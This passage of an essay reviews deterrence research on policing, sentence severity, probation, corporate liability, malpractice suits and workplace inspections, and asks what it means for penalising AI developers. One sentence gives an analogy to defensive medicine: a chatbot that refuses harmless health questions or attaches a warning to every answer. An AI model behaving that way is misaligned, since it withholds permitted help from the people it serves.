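Police numbers and crime affect each other. A city with rising crime hires more officers, so a simple comparison can make it look as if police cause crime. The best studies therefore use changes in policing unrelated to the crime rate, and Nagin's *Deterrence* describes several. In September 1944, the occupying German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud was much less affected. In Washington, DC, the terrorism alert level rose and fell four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Police presence appears to have risen by about half during the high alerts, and crime around the National Mall fell by a statistically significant amount.

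In a randomized experiment on the same question, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled police patrols at some crime "hot spots". Calls to the police about crime fell by only 6% to 13%. A later review covered nine evaluations of such patrols, and seven found significant reductions. Crime did not simply move to neighbouring streets, and in some studies those streets improved as well.

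The evidence on severity is less encouraging. Nagin picks out five studies of the threat of imprisonment as convincing:

| Threat | How the researchers isolated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short jail term for not paying a court fine | Randomized trial | Substantial effect on payment |
| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | Offenders with two such convictions, compared with similar offenders tried twice but convicted once | Arrests about 20% lower |
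| Long federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | Adults compared with juveniles, and Richmond with similar cities | No apparent effect |
| Adult courts from age 18 in Florida | Offending just before and just after the eighteenth birthday | Tiny, not statistically significant |
| Adult courts, in a national survey of young men | Answers before and after reaching the age of adulthood | Perceived risk of jail for car theft rose 5.2 points, with no convincing change in behaviour |

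Even in the Californian case, the cost of imprisoning someone for 25 years probably far exceeds the benefit of preventing crimes through that threat. Nagin concludes that punishment has diminishing returns. The first few days in a cell deter a good deal, but lengthening a sentence from 19 to 20 years adds little or no deterrence.

### What an arrest costs before any sentence

Nagin claims that the certainty of *apprehension* deters more than the severity of punishment, which is narrower than the "certainty beats severity" summary people often give of this research. The certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities that the police catch the offender, that a prosecutor brings a charge, that a court convicts, and that the conviction leads to a sanction. Nagin limits the claim to apprehension because nearly all the evidence concerns the first of these. A law that makes prison mandatory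 after conviction also makes punishment more certain, but we cannot tell from the research on policing whether such a law deters anyone.

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a widely read summary of Nagin's work, puts it more strongly, calling the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment." The punishment still matters, because Nagin interprets the trial with unpaid fines as showing that getting caught must have unpleasant consequences, though they need not be draconian.

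An arrest has consequences whatever a court later decides. Family and friends disapprove, and the person may lose a job or standing in the community. Nagin thinks these informal consequences may be far worse than the legal ones, which would explain why offenders respond to the risk of arrest more than to the length of the sentence.

The closest equivalent to an arrest for an AI company is probably a lawsuit or a news story that names it. In the earlier example, a $10 million harm has a 50% chance of passing each of the five steps from harm to payment, so the expected payment is about $310,000. Suppose that being publicly named as the cause would also cost the company $2 million in lost customers and management time, even if it never paid damages. This requires only that the harm be noticed and traced, which has a 25% chance, so the expected informal cost is $500,000. Making it certain that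 someone notices the harm would double the total expected cost, from about $810,000 to $1.6 million, while making it certain that a plaintiff could prove the claim would raise it only to about $1.1 million. The informal cost may shrink with repetition. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) notes that repeat offenders have already suffered the consequences of being labelled criminals, and a company that has faced fifty lawsuits may likewise lose little reputation from another.

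Nagin also says police can deter crime by tracking down offenders afterward or by standing where a crime would otherwise happen, as what he calls sentinels. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels. Faster responses to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the crime, when the offender has gone. AI harms that surface years after a model's release create an extreme version of this problem. An inspector who can see what a developer is doing before release is closer to a sentinel than an investigator who arrives after the damage.

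### The argument that severity matters too

Some researchers think the weak results for severity come from faulty statistics. Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, start from the fact that the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction and the length of the sentence multiply, like the steps from harm to payment. Together they give the time in prison that an offender can expect, and if any one of them is zero, so is that time. Many studies instead use an equation that adds the parts:

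crime rate = a + b × (arrest rate) + c × (conviction rate) + d × (average sentence)

In this equation, an extra year of prison has the same effect whether the police arrest everyone or no one. But deterrence theory doesn't imply that a sentence will frighten people who can't be caught, so a researcher who finds that d is close to zero may be wrong to conclude that sentences don't matter.

Mendes and McDonald sorted 39 published analyses by how their equations combined the parts of punishment, such as certainty and severity. Of the 24 that multiplied the parts, 15 found that severity reduced crime, but almost none of those that added them did. They then reanalyzed a study of crime in US states in 1970 that had found no effect of sentence length. When expected time in prison was the only measure of punishment, longer expected time went with lower rates of robbery, burglary and larceny. When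 they gave each part its own weight, longer sentences still went with less robbery and burglary but made no difference to larceny, for which the expected punishment was only about three days.

The argument is logical, but the evidence for it is weaker. Expected time in prison includes the chance of arrest, so it could predict crime even if offenders ignored the length of sentences. The data also cover only 31 or 32 states in a single year, which makes it hard to tell whether longer sentences reduced crime or low crime left room in the prisons for longer sentences.

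Durlauf and Nagin point out another problem with data like these. If two cities each have 1,000 burglaries and send 100 burglars to prison, but the police in one record only 500 of the burglaries, that city will seem to have half the crime and twice the certainty of punishment. Mendes and McDonald checked for this problem, and their result for expected punishment still held. Anyone comparing AI incident counts with enforcement rates would have to make a similar check.

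*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* suggests that the preference for certain over severe punishment is partly a historical accident. Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, who founded deterrence theory in the eighteenth century, wrote when punishments were harsh but inconsistent, so it made sense for them to want milder, more reliable ones. The paper also quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who wondered why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years.

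Nagin accepts that a sure arrest with no consequence would not deter, and Mendes and McDonald accept that a severe sentence nobody receives would not either. They disagree about how much deterrence comes from making already severe penalties more severe. Whether an AI penalty is already severe depends on who pays it. A $1 million fine is close to nothing for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so raising it could deter much more, but the same fine might be enough to close a small deployer.

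### Swift punishment and delayed punishment

Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) was designed to make punishment fast and certain but mild. Offenders on ordinary probation could often miss appointments and fail drug tests repeatedly before a judge sent them to prison for a long time. Under HOPE, a judge warned them that every violation would lead promptly to a short stay in jail. Positive drug tests among participants fell from 53% to 9% in the first three months, according to the National Institute of Justice. In a randomized trial, police arrested 21% of HOPE probationers for new crimes within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009, *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*).

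By 2015, programs similar to HOPE had started in 28 states, one Indian nation and one Canadian province, according to a later National Institute of Justice article. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues tested the model again by randomly assigning more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation (*Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment*, 2016). This time the two groups had largely similar arrest rates, and at two of the four sites more HOPE probationers had their probation revoked. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programs, judged the new study well conducted and thought the wide expansion might have been premature.

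It isn't clear why the results differed. The Hawaiian judge may have had unusual personal authority, or ordinary probation in Hawaii may have been unusually lax. Either way, HOPE punished people for breaking probation rules, and in the larger trial this did not reduce the crimes those rules were meant to prevent. Similarly, an agency that quickly fines AI companies for late safety reports might get punctual reports and just as many accidents.

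Researchers have studied speed far less than certainty or severity. Nagin says this is because speed is hard to measure and its effect is ambiguous even in theory. Delay makes a fine cheaper, but someone facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with, and so may a manager who is a defendant.

People also don't discount the future at a steady rate, as a finance department does. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (Wang and Pei, 2019) models a penalty t years away as feeling like its full size divided by (1 + kt), where k measures how strongly a person favours the present. With k at 0.5, a penalty one year away feels two-thirds as large as an immediate one. At eight years it feels a fifth as large, and at nine years 18%. Shortening a lawsuit from nine years to eight would therefore barely affect such a person, while a small consequence within months would register strongly. In a survey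 of 207 people, Wang and Pei found that some did not discount at all, while the rest varied widely. A company's response to delay may thus depend on who is in charge.

Direct experiments on delay are scarce. In one, reported in 2021, Johannes Buckenmaier, Eugen Dimant and colleagues varied when participants learned whether they would be punished and when the punishment took effect. Deterrence was strongest when both happened immediately or both happened as late as possible, and weaker in between. Late punishment may have deterred people because a long, uncertain wait is itself unpleasant. But laboratory delays are much shorter than eight years of litigation, and participants, unlike a company's employees, can't leave for another job before the verdict.

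### Students deciding whether to obey a rule

Unlike crime statistics, laboratory experiments let researchers change the certainty of a penalty while holding its expected cost fixed. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen 2009; final version in the Southern Economic Journal, 2012) did this with 139 students at the University of Queensland. In each of 30 rounds, students received a profit and chose whether to comply with a regulation. Complying had a fixed cost, while violating the regulation risked an inspection and a fine. Students earned an average of 30 Australian dollars, part of which depended on one randomly drawn round.

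Suppose complying with a rule costs $5. Under one policy, an inspector catches 20% of violators and fines them $20. Under another, an inspector catches 80% and fines them $5. The expected fine is $4 in both cases. Under the first policy, a cautious person might comply, paying $5 to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing $20. Under the second, nobody has a financial reason to comply, because the fine is no higher than the cost of complying.

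Friesen's students behaved much as this suggests. She compared policies with the same expected fine, and in ten of these comparisons compliance cost more than that fine. As inspections became more likely and fines smaller, compliance fell significantly in six of the ten, rose in two and did not change significantly in the other two. Severity therefore deterred more than certainty, the opposite of what most crime studies find. When compliance was cheaper than the expected fine, the results were mixed.

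Attitudes to risk can explain much of the difference. Friesen also had each student choose between safer and riskier lotteries, and 83% were risk-averse. Under Becker's theory, such people should respond more to severity than to certainty. In an earlier experiment by Michael Block and Vernon Gerety, students responded more to larger fines, while prisoners responded more to a higher chance of detection. Friesen argues that students are the better guide to regulatory compliance because they often become the managers who make such decisions.

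That is a reasonable argument, but her students also differed from managers in other ways. She told them the exact chance of an inspection, so they didn't have to guess it from what had happened to other people. They could lose only a few dollars, and they didn't have to worry about shame, a career or a rival company. The experiment is good evidence that a large, unlikely penalty can deter people who know the odds, but nobody knows the odds that an AI developer will pay for a harm that has never happened before.

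### Penalties that nobody has seen

People treat small probabilities differently depending on how they learn about them. In experiments reported by Greg Barron and Ido Erev in 2003, participants chose repeatedly between unmarked buttons and saw what each choice paid. They behaved as though rare outcomes were less likely than they really were. When people read the odds instead, they usually give rare outcomes too much weight.

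In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Elke Weber, Barron and Erev compared people who were told the odds with people who had to learn them by trying each option as often as they liked. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those told the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had to learn them. Many in the second group stopped after a few tries, and someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

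AI developers face a similar choice, because a safeguard is a small, certain loss and skipping it brings a small chance of a much larger one. Suppose that ten similar companies each have a 1% chance per year of a ruinous judgment. After four years, there is a 67% chance that none has suffered one, or 96% if the yearly chance is 0.1%. In that case, an executive who judges the risk by what has happened to competitors would see no reason for concern, although the risk has not changed.

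Such an executive may treat the probability as zero. Raising the maximum fine from $1 billion to $10 billion would then have no effect on the decision, because the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by that probability. This is the most troubling implication of the research for penalties on rare AI harms, since the standard economic remedy for a low chance of paying is to multiply the penalty many times over.

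Lawyers may change this by putting the risk in numbers, as Friesen's instructions did. If they tell the board there is a 2% chance of a $500 million judgment, directors may give that risk too much weight. Durlauf and Nagin, in later work that Mapping Ignorance summarizes, reason that if people overestimate rare events, even a small rise in a very low perceived chance of detection could have a large effect. But Ryan Jessup, Anthony Bishara and Jerome Busemeyer found in 2008 that when people had both stated odds and feedback on their choices, the feedback reduced the extra weight they had given to small probabilities. A warning that lawyers repeat every year will therefore probably have less effect if nothing happens.

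Frequent small penalties avoid the problem because people can learn from them. They require violations that happen often, such as a skipped test or a missing record. The disappointing replication of HOPE is a reason to choose the duties that companies are penalized for breaking carefully, so that obeying them also makes a company safer.

### Surveys of managers and studies of corporate crime

Researchers can rarely watch managers decide whether to break the law, so some ask people how they would act in fictional situations. In 1996, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business-school students stories about a manager tempted to fix prices, pay a bribe, falsify sales figures or exceed a pollution limit. The details varied from story to story, and the students estimated how likely they were to commit the offence themselves. Both legal penalties and informal ones, such as disgrace, reduced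 their willingness to offend, but mostly among students who did not think the act was very wrong. Penalties and benefits hardly mattered to students with strong moral objections.

The result suggests that penalties mainly deter people who see nothing seriously wrong with the risk they are taking. That may describe much of the technology industry, where releasing a model with a known weakness can look like ordinary business. If so, a penalty's effect also depends on who in the company makes the final decision. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, gave similar scenarios to professionals who manage companies' environmental compliance. They chose this method because it is hard to separate certainty from severity without knowing what regulated businesses believe about each. Answers about imaginary situations may still poorly predict what people do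 when a real release date is approaching.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) gathered 265 eligible quantitative studies on whether laws, inspections and sanctions reduce corporate offending. Much of the evidence consists of correlations between government action and offending at a single point in time, and the table gives their averages. A positive number means that more government action went with less offending, and 1 would be a perfect relationship.

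| Type of government action | Effect on individuals | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 0.029 (11 estimates) | 0.083 (10 estimates) |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 0.095* (2 estimates) | −0.061 (18 estimates) |
| Several types together | 0.096* (5 estimates) | 0.114* (6 estimates) |

\* Statistically significant.

These effects are weak, since a correlation of 0.114 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. The evidence on regulation is also inconsistent. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large deterrent effect, while the 18 correlations showed a slight relationship in the opposite direction. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) later analysed 80 estimates from 58 studies and again found that only a mixture of measures consistently affected both individuals and companies. They suggest combining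 regular inspections with some cooperation or education, and keeping tougher measures available.

The evidence for using a mixture of measures is thin. The estimates in the table come from comparisons at one point in time, so companies that face several measures may differ in other ways from those that face one. Simpson and colleagues also found that studies with weaker designs tended to report stronger deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller than the averages. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) used their own data to show the problems with pooling studies when researchers disagree about what corporate crime is. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) then set out a plan for an updated review in *Protocol for Corporate Crime Deterrence*.

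The absence of a clear effect could reflect poor data as easily as ineffective penalties. Researchers can count only the corporate crimes that someone discovers, so a tougher regulator may record more offences even as companies commit fewer. Randomized workplace inspections, discussed in the next section, offer a cleaner test. The review is also a weak guide to AI products, because nearly half of its estimates concern environmental offences, another 30% concern financial ones, and only one (0.6%) concerns consumer safety.

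### From burglars to AI developers

Of the findings from crime research, the one on perceived risk probably carries over best to AI companies. A review by the research firm NSI (2024) concludes that people's estimates of the risk of punishment often affect how much they break rules. There is no obvious reason why this would not hold in companies too. Learning from experience should also carry over, because executives watch what happens to competitors much as burglars hear what happens to other burglars.

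Other features of street crime do not carry over to companies, and several of these differences make severity more important. The National Institute of Justice attributes the weak effect of long sentences partly to criminals' limited knowledge of the penalties for specific crimes. A large AI company has lawyers who know the penalties. It also plans years ahead, whereas many offenders are young and grow out of crime. Nagin cites a study in which released prisoners aged 40 or over were 56% less likely than those aged 24 or under to be rearrested for violence within three years. A distant judgment may therefore deter a company even if it would not deter a teenager, unless the manager making the decision expects to have left by then.

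Reputation probably also matters more for a company, since it depends on investors, customers and prospective employees. Simpson and colleagues suspect that some of the apparent effect of prosecution comes from bad publicity. If so, a penalty that nobody hears about, such as a confidential settlement, would deter less than its size implies.

Most street criminals also know that they are about to commit a crime, so a patrol car reminds them of a risk they already understand. A developer that underestimates its risks may not realize that it is doing anything wrong. The Danish evidence suggests that the mere presence of inspectors may not be enough, because fraud, which happens out of sight, depended much less on the presence of police than robbery did. To act as a sentinel in an AI company, an inspector would have to understand the tests as well as see them.

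Prisons prevent some crime by locking people up, whether or not the threat of prison deters anyone. Durlauf and Nagin stress that studies linking imprisonment to lower crime often can't separate this effect from deterrence. Taking away a company's permission to operate has a similar effect, but damages don't if the company can pay them.

Finally, criminologists measure averages over thousands of people, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. With so few developers, an agency can supervise them more easily, as police watch a few street corners, but an average reduction in risk is less reassuring. A city that cuts crime by 10% has done well, even though many burglars ignored the patrols. If closer supervision cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe by 10%, 90% of the risk would remain, and a single developer that ignored the threat of penalties could be enough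 to cause the disaster.

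## Natural experiments on firms facing liability and inspection

In a natural experiment, a law, a lottery or an accident of timing subjects some firms to a rule but not other, similar firms, and researchers compare the two groups. The firms in these studies had their own money at stake, unlike the students and compliance managers who answered questions about imaginary companies. Researchers need a good comparison group, as they do in studies of policing, because agencies inspect the worst firms most often. The best evidence comes from oil drillers, factories and hospitals, and its relevance to AI depends on which kind of AI company each resembles.

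### Harm that takes decades to appear

Asbestos is the standard example of a harm that surfaces long after the decision that caused it. Clarence Borel began installing insulation in 1936, stopped work with diseased lungs in 1969 and died the next year of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In 1973, 37 years after his first exposure, a federal appeals court held the manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn him (*Borel v. Fibreboard*). At the 12% discount rate in the earlier safeguard example, a dollar due in 37 years is worth about 1.5 cents today. Even at 5%, it is worth only 16 cents.

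Many later victims waited as long and received less. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. A trust began paying the company's victims in 1988 but soon ran short of money, and since 1995 it has paid most of them 10% or less of the agreed value of their claims. American asbestos consumption peaked in 1973 and then fell steeply, but nobody can tell from the consumption figures how much of the fall was due to the lawsuits and how much to federal limits on workplace exposure, which also date from the early 1970s.

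Large damages also give a firm a strong reason to avoid paying, and the years between exposure and disease give it many ways to do so, as Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) point out in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. A manufacturer can stop doing a dangerous task itself and buy the finished part from a small firm, which will have few assets when the workers fall ill.

Ringleb and Wiggins tested whether companies avoid liability by handing dangerous work to new firms. They ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, which spans the early-1970s change in liability rules. In a later book chapter, they link that change to substantial shifts in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors, and conclude that such divestiture may be a significant problem. This evidence is indirect because entry figures don't show whether any particular company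 handed a dangerous task to a new one. The first federal workplace safety rules arrived in the same years and may also have changed which firms wanted to work in hazardous industries. The study did not measure whether workers became sicker.

In *Growing Out of Trouble?*, Gormley and Matsa (2010) found a different reaction among companies whose workers had handled a chemical newly identified as a carcinogen. Many of these companies, especially the financially weak ones, bought large, unrelated businesses that generated plenty of cash. Their share prices tended to fall when they announced the purchases, and the pattern depended on how much stock the managers held and how well outsiders could monitor them. Gormley and Matsa infer that the managers were mainly protecting themselves. The purchases may have improved victims' chances of being paid, whereas moving a hazard into a thinly funded firm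 reduces them, but neither reaction makes the work safer.

### Companies that cannot pay

A 2001 Texas law is the clearest test of the judgment-proof problem. Previously, a small oil driller could pump a well dry, go bankrupt and leave the state to seal the hole, which can leak into groundwater. The law required drillers to buy a bond, a kind of private insurance covering environmental costs beyond the firm's own assets. Insurers based each driller's premium on its finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

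Boomhower (2019) studied the effects of the bond requirement in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* and its online appendix. Every driller must renew its licence each year in a month that the state regulator assigns, and the bond became compulsory at the first renewal after February 2002. For most of the following year, Boomhower could therefore compare drillers that already had bonds with similar drillers whose renewal was not yet due. On this comparison, the bond cut oil and gas output by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms. In the years just before and after, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on their output.

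The rule also drove many small firms out of the industry. In the year it took effect, 14.9% of drillers left, up from 9.2% the year before. The exit rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of firms but barely changed among the largest fifth, going from 7.0% to 7.1%. Departing firms had been abandoning about 16 unsealed wells a month across the state, and this fell to about three. The number of abandoned wells per site also fell by more than two-thirds, so smaller firms leaving fewer wells does not fully explain the drop.

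Violations of environmental rules fell by about 23%, partly because practices improved. The American Economic Association notes that the drillers with the worst records also left the market and that larger, more careful firms took over their production. The evidence for exits, wells and violations is weaker than the evidence for output because it relies on a comparison of the periods before and after the rule, and other things may have changed in 2002. The large firms remained steady, which is somewhat reassuring because a broad economic or legal change would probably have affected them too.

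Two features of the Texas case limit what we can learn from it about AI. The state licensed every driller, so it already knew which firm was responsible for each well, and the bond only had to ensure that someone could pay. Insurers also had years of safety records to use in setting prices. Some of the firms that left were probably poor but harmless, since a fifth of all drillers earned less than about $27,000 a year.

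Strict liability without required security has had more mixed results. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared unintended releases of toxic substances across US states, some of which hold polluters strictly liable under their own versions of Superfund, the federal clean-up law. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases. But in the states that had it, smaller firms were associated with more releases, which suggests that they may have specialized in riskier processes. Because states choose their own rules, part of the difference between them may come from whatever led some to adopt strict liability.

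Alberini and Austin found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to the liability rules, which partly conflicts with Ringleb and Wiggins, who found substantial changes in how many were entering. The studies cover different periods, comparisons and harms. A chemical spill usually shows up at once, while an occupational cancer may take thirty years, so a firm has more to gain from moving the cancer risk elsewhere. Both studies are consistent with dangerous work moving towards companies that cannot pay for the harm, but their findings differ on whether new companies appear to take on that work.

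More recently, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman's *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* followed individual American oil wells as owners sold them. Owners were especially likely to sell wells that brought in little revenue, and the buyers tended to have little revenue themselves. The wells went on producing about as much as similar ones, but the new owners were less likely to seal them. An AI company could similarly sell an ageing product, along with the duty to monitor it, to a firm with almost no assets.

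### Malpractice suits and the quality of care

If liability deters harm in any field, it should do so in medicine. Unlike in asbestos cases, the injury usually appears soon, the patient knows who treated them, and there are records. Malpractice suits are also common. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that 31% of American physicians have been sued during their careers, although more than 70% of those suits ended without a payment.

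Most studies of malpractice liability find little sign that it improves care. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies that compared doctors or hospitals facing more and less risk of suits. Of 20 studies of patient deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between that risk and the death rate, and the other five found only limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of hospital readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Results in obstetrics were more mixed, with nine studies finding no link and seven finding limited evidence of one.

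*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, gives two reasons for caution. The review grouped subtle legal changes with other measures of risk, such as insurance premiums and past claims, which may have made an effect harder to find. Physicians also tend to know little about their state's law and do not adjust to actual differences in their liability risk. Small clinics that use AI products may likewise be unaware of the liability rules that apply to them, in which case those rules would not change their conduct.

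Courtemanche and Garuccio's review of more than 100 pieces of evidence concentrates on what happened when states changed their malpractice rules. The change researchers have studied most is a cap on damages for pain and suffering. In the better-designed studies of such caps and of malpractice reform in general, doctors' liability risk usually fell, with ten findings of a decrease, three of no change and none of an increase. Patients did not generally do worse afterwards, though some studies report more deaths from surgical or medical complications, more safety incidents or more trouble in childbirth after a cap. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in lower awards, paid for the review, but the review's conclusion on quality of care is close to that of Mello and colleagues.

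While caps only reduce awards, *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares liability with no liability at all, using the US military's own hospitals. Serving soldiers could not sue over negligent care in these hospitals, but their spouses and children could, as could soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. When the military closed a base hospital, its patients had to go elsewhere, so soldiers' right to sue changed for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity cut spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

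The threat of a suit led doctors to order more care, with no measurable benefit to patients. Economists call this defensive medicine. The military result has limits, because soldiers are mostly young and fit, so slightly worse treatment might not show up in their records, and military doctors still answer to their superiors. Most civilian doctors also carry insurance that pays the damages, but they still face the stress, lost time and harm to their reputation.

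Two findings in the same literature are more encouraging about liability, and neither depends on the size of awards. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the whole award from any one defendant, whatever its share of the blame. Some states limited this rule, which may leave careless doctors less able to rely on a richer co-defendant, such as a hospital. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six findings of better results for mothers and babies after such limits, three of no change and none of worse results. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found in 2016 that when states raised the legal standard of care, maternal injuries and preventable complications fell in areas where care had been poor and did not change detectably where it had been good.

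An AI company's equivalent of defensive medicine might be a chatbot that refuses harmless health questions or attaches a warning to every answer. The work on standards gives some reason to think that a clear duty can improve the weakest performers, but American courts have had almost no time to work out what competence means for a company that builds or operates a chatbot, compared with decades for obstetricians.

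### Random inspections with small fines

In 2016, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections among 8 million workplaces. At that rate, the average workplace would be inspected about once a century. OSHA's fines are also low, according to a draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017). If employers considered only the chance and size of a fine, the agency should have almost no effect on them.

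In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched 409 firms in dangerous industries that California inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar firms that had not had an inspection. They followed both groups between 1996 and 2006. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales and no increase in closures.

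The study is not a true experiment because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but were not chosen. They had to build a comparison group from similar firms, so a Department of Labor review rated the evidence as moderate. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited.

Random selection solved the first problem. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA chose some of its inspections at random from lists of the most dangerous workplaces, and the same three researchers obtained the lists. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the analysis, reports that among 13,251 workplaces, those OSHA chose had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years than the rest. The result narrowly missed statistical significance. Among workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection.

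Arnold Ventures calls the 4% figure conservative because it doesn't account for OSHA inspecting 24% of the comparison workplaces within three years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection in the same program prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent between about $1,400 and $4,250 per injury prevented, while a serious injury costs the economy roughly $50,000. Employers' own spending on safety would have to be large for the total cost to exceed the savings.

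*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) used a different feature of the program, the injury rate above which workplaces went on OSHA's main inspection list. Workplaces just above this cutoff were 22.7 percentage points more likely to get a planned inspection than nearly identical ones just below it. An inspection reduced injuries by about 20%, though this estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, and mostly to manufacturers. Li and Singleton note that most earlier studies found little or no effect. When they used only a single year of data, as a consulting firm had done in an earlier report, they also found a small and statistically insignificant effect.

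The newer estimates of the change in injuries range widely, from 3% to 20%, but all are reductions. The correlations in the corporate crime research are not as consistent in direction. It isn't clear how the inspections worked. A visit may have frightened managers, or an inspector may have told them about a missing guardrail. A workplace that had just been inspected had little reason to expect another visit soon.

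Inspecting one company apparently does little to change safety at others. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, found that a random inspection reduced serious injuries by 2.2% at the same company's other sites, and by 7.7% at its other sites in the same region. They could not detect an effect on neighbouring firms, even in the same industry. Inspectors treat a violation more severely if another site of the same company has already had one, so head offices have a reason to warn their other sites. Competitors don't have this incentive and may never hear about the inspection.

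### Press releases about fines

In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a fixed amount, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. They named the firm and described what inspectors had found, so competitors could learn about it. Some regions had already been doing this. In one of them, OSHA issued $73,275 in fines after inspecting a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the town's newspaper ran the story the same day.

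OSHA publicized fines above a threshold of about $40,000, which it kept secret so that firms could not bargain their fines down to just below it. A firm fined $39,000 and one fined $41,000 had committed similar violations and owed similar amounts, but only the second appeared in the news. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this difference to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine, measuring the behaviour of neighbouring firms that OSHA had not fined.

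An OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, or 1.7 fewer per inspection. The effect weakened with distance but reached as far as 50 kilometres. Serious accidents also fell. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. His 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more, so the exact number is uncertain, but either estimate implies that publicity is far cheaper than inspections.

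Neighbouring workplaces seem to have improved compliance because they feared how their workers would react. Compliance improved substantially after a press release where unions were strong, even at workplaces without a union, but did not improve where unions were weak. Customers may also have mattered. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about the manufacturer's violations. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients worried more about the press release than about the fine.

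Li and Singleton found no significant difference between union and non-union workplaces in how much an inspection helped. An inspector can order a machine guard whether or not the workers are unionized, but bad publicity works only if someone who hears it can make the company suffer. The publicity result doesn't rule out an effect of fines, because the press releases reported fines large enough to be news. The environmental economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, whom Johnson cites, found that pollution inspections reduced violations across a whole state when they ended in a fine but had no detectable effect otherwise.

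### Larger awards compared with security, inspection and publicity

The studies changed different parts of the expected sanction, and most left the nominal size of the penalty alone.

| What changed | Size of the penalty | What happened | Closest AI setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits over slow diseases in the 1970s | Larger, but distant | Small firms' entry into risky sectors changed | A developer that leaves risky uses to small deployers |
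| State strict liability for toxic releases | Same, but easier to win | Fewer releases, though small firms had more | Deployers of many sizes |
| Texas bond rule | Same, but easier to collect | Violations down 23%, and far fewer abandoned wells | Small developers and deployers |
| Caps on malpractice awards | Smaller | Mostly no change in patients' health | Professional deployers, such as hospitals |
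| No right to sue in military hospitals | Zero | Spending down 5%, with no measurable harm | Professional deployers |
| Workplace inspections | Same | Injuries down 3% to 20% | Deployers that use AI at many sites |
| Press releases about fines | Nearly the same | Violations at neighbours down 73% | Large developers |

Security, inspection and publicity appear to have done more than the size of awards, but the percentages measure different things. The 73% fall in violations counts broken rules, many of them minor, while the inspection studies counted injuries, which also depend on luck and on hazards that no rule covers.

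The weak results for award size come almost entirely from studies of doctors, most of whom have insurers who pay the award. None of these studies varied the size of awards against a large, solvent company that pays out of its own funds, as the biggest AI developers would if a family sued. The Texas rule is, if anything, evidence that financial pressure works. It did not raise damages, but it made small drillers pay for their risk every year instead of never, and they reacted sharply. Money seems to matter when the person making the decision has to pay, and raising an award that an insurer will pay, or that nobody can collect, does not make that person pay more.

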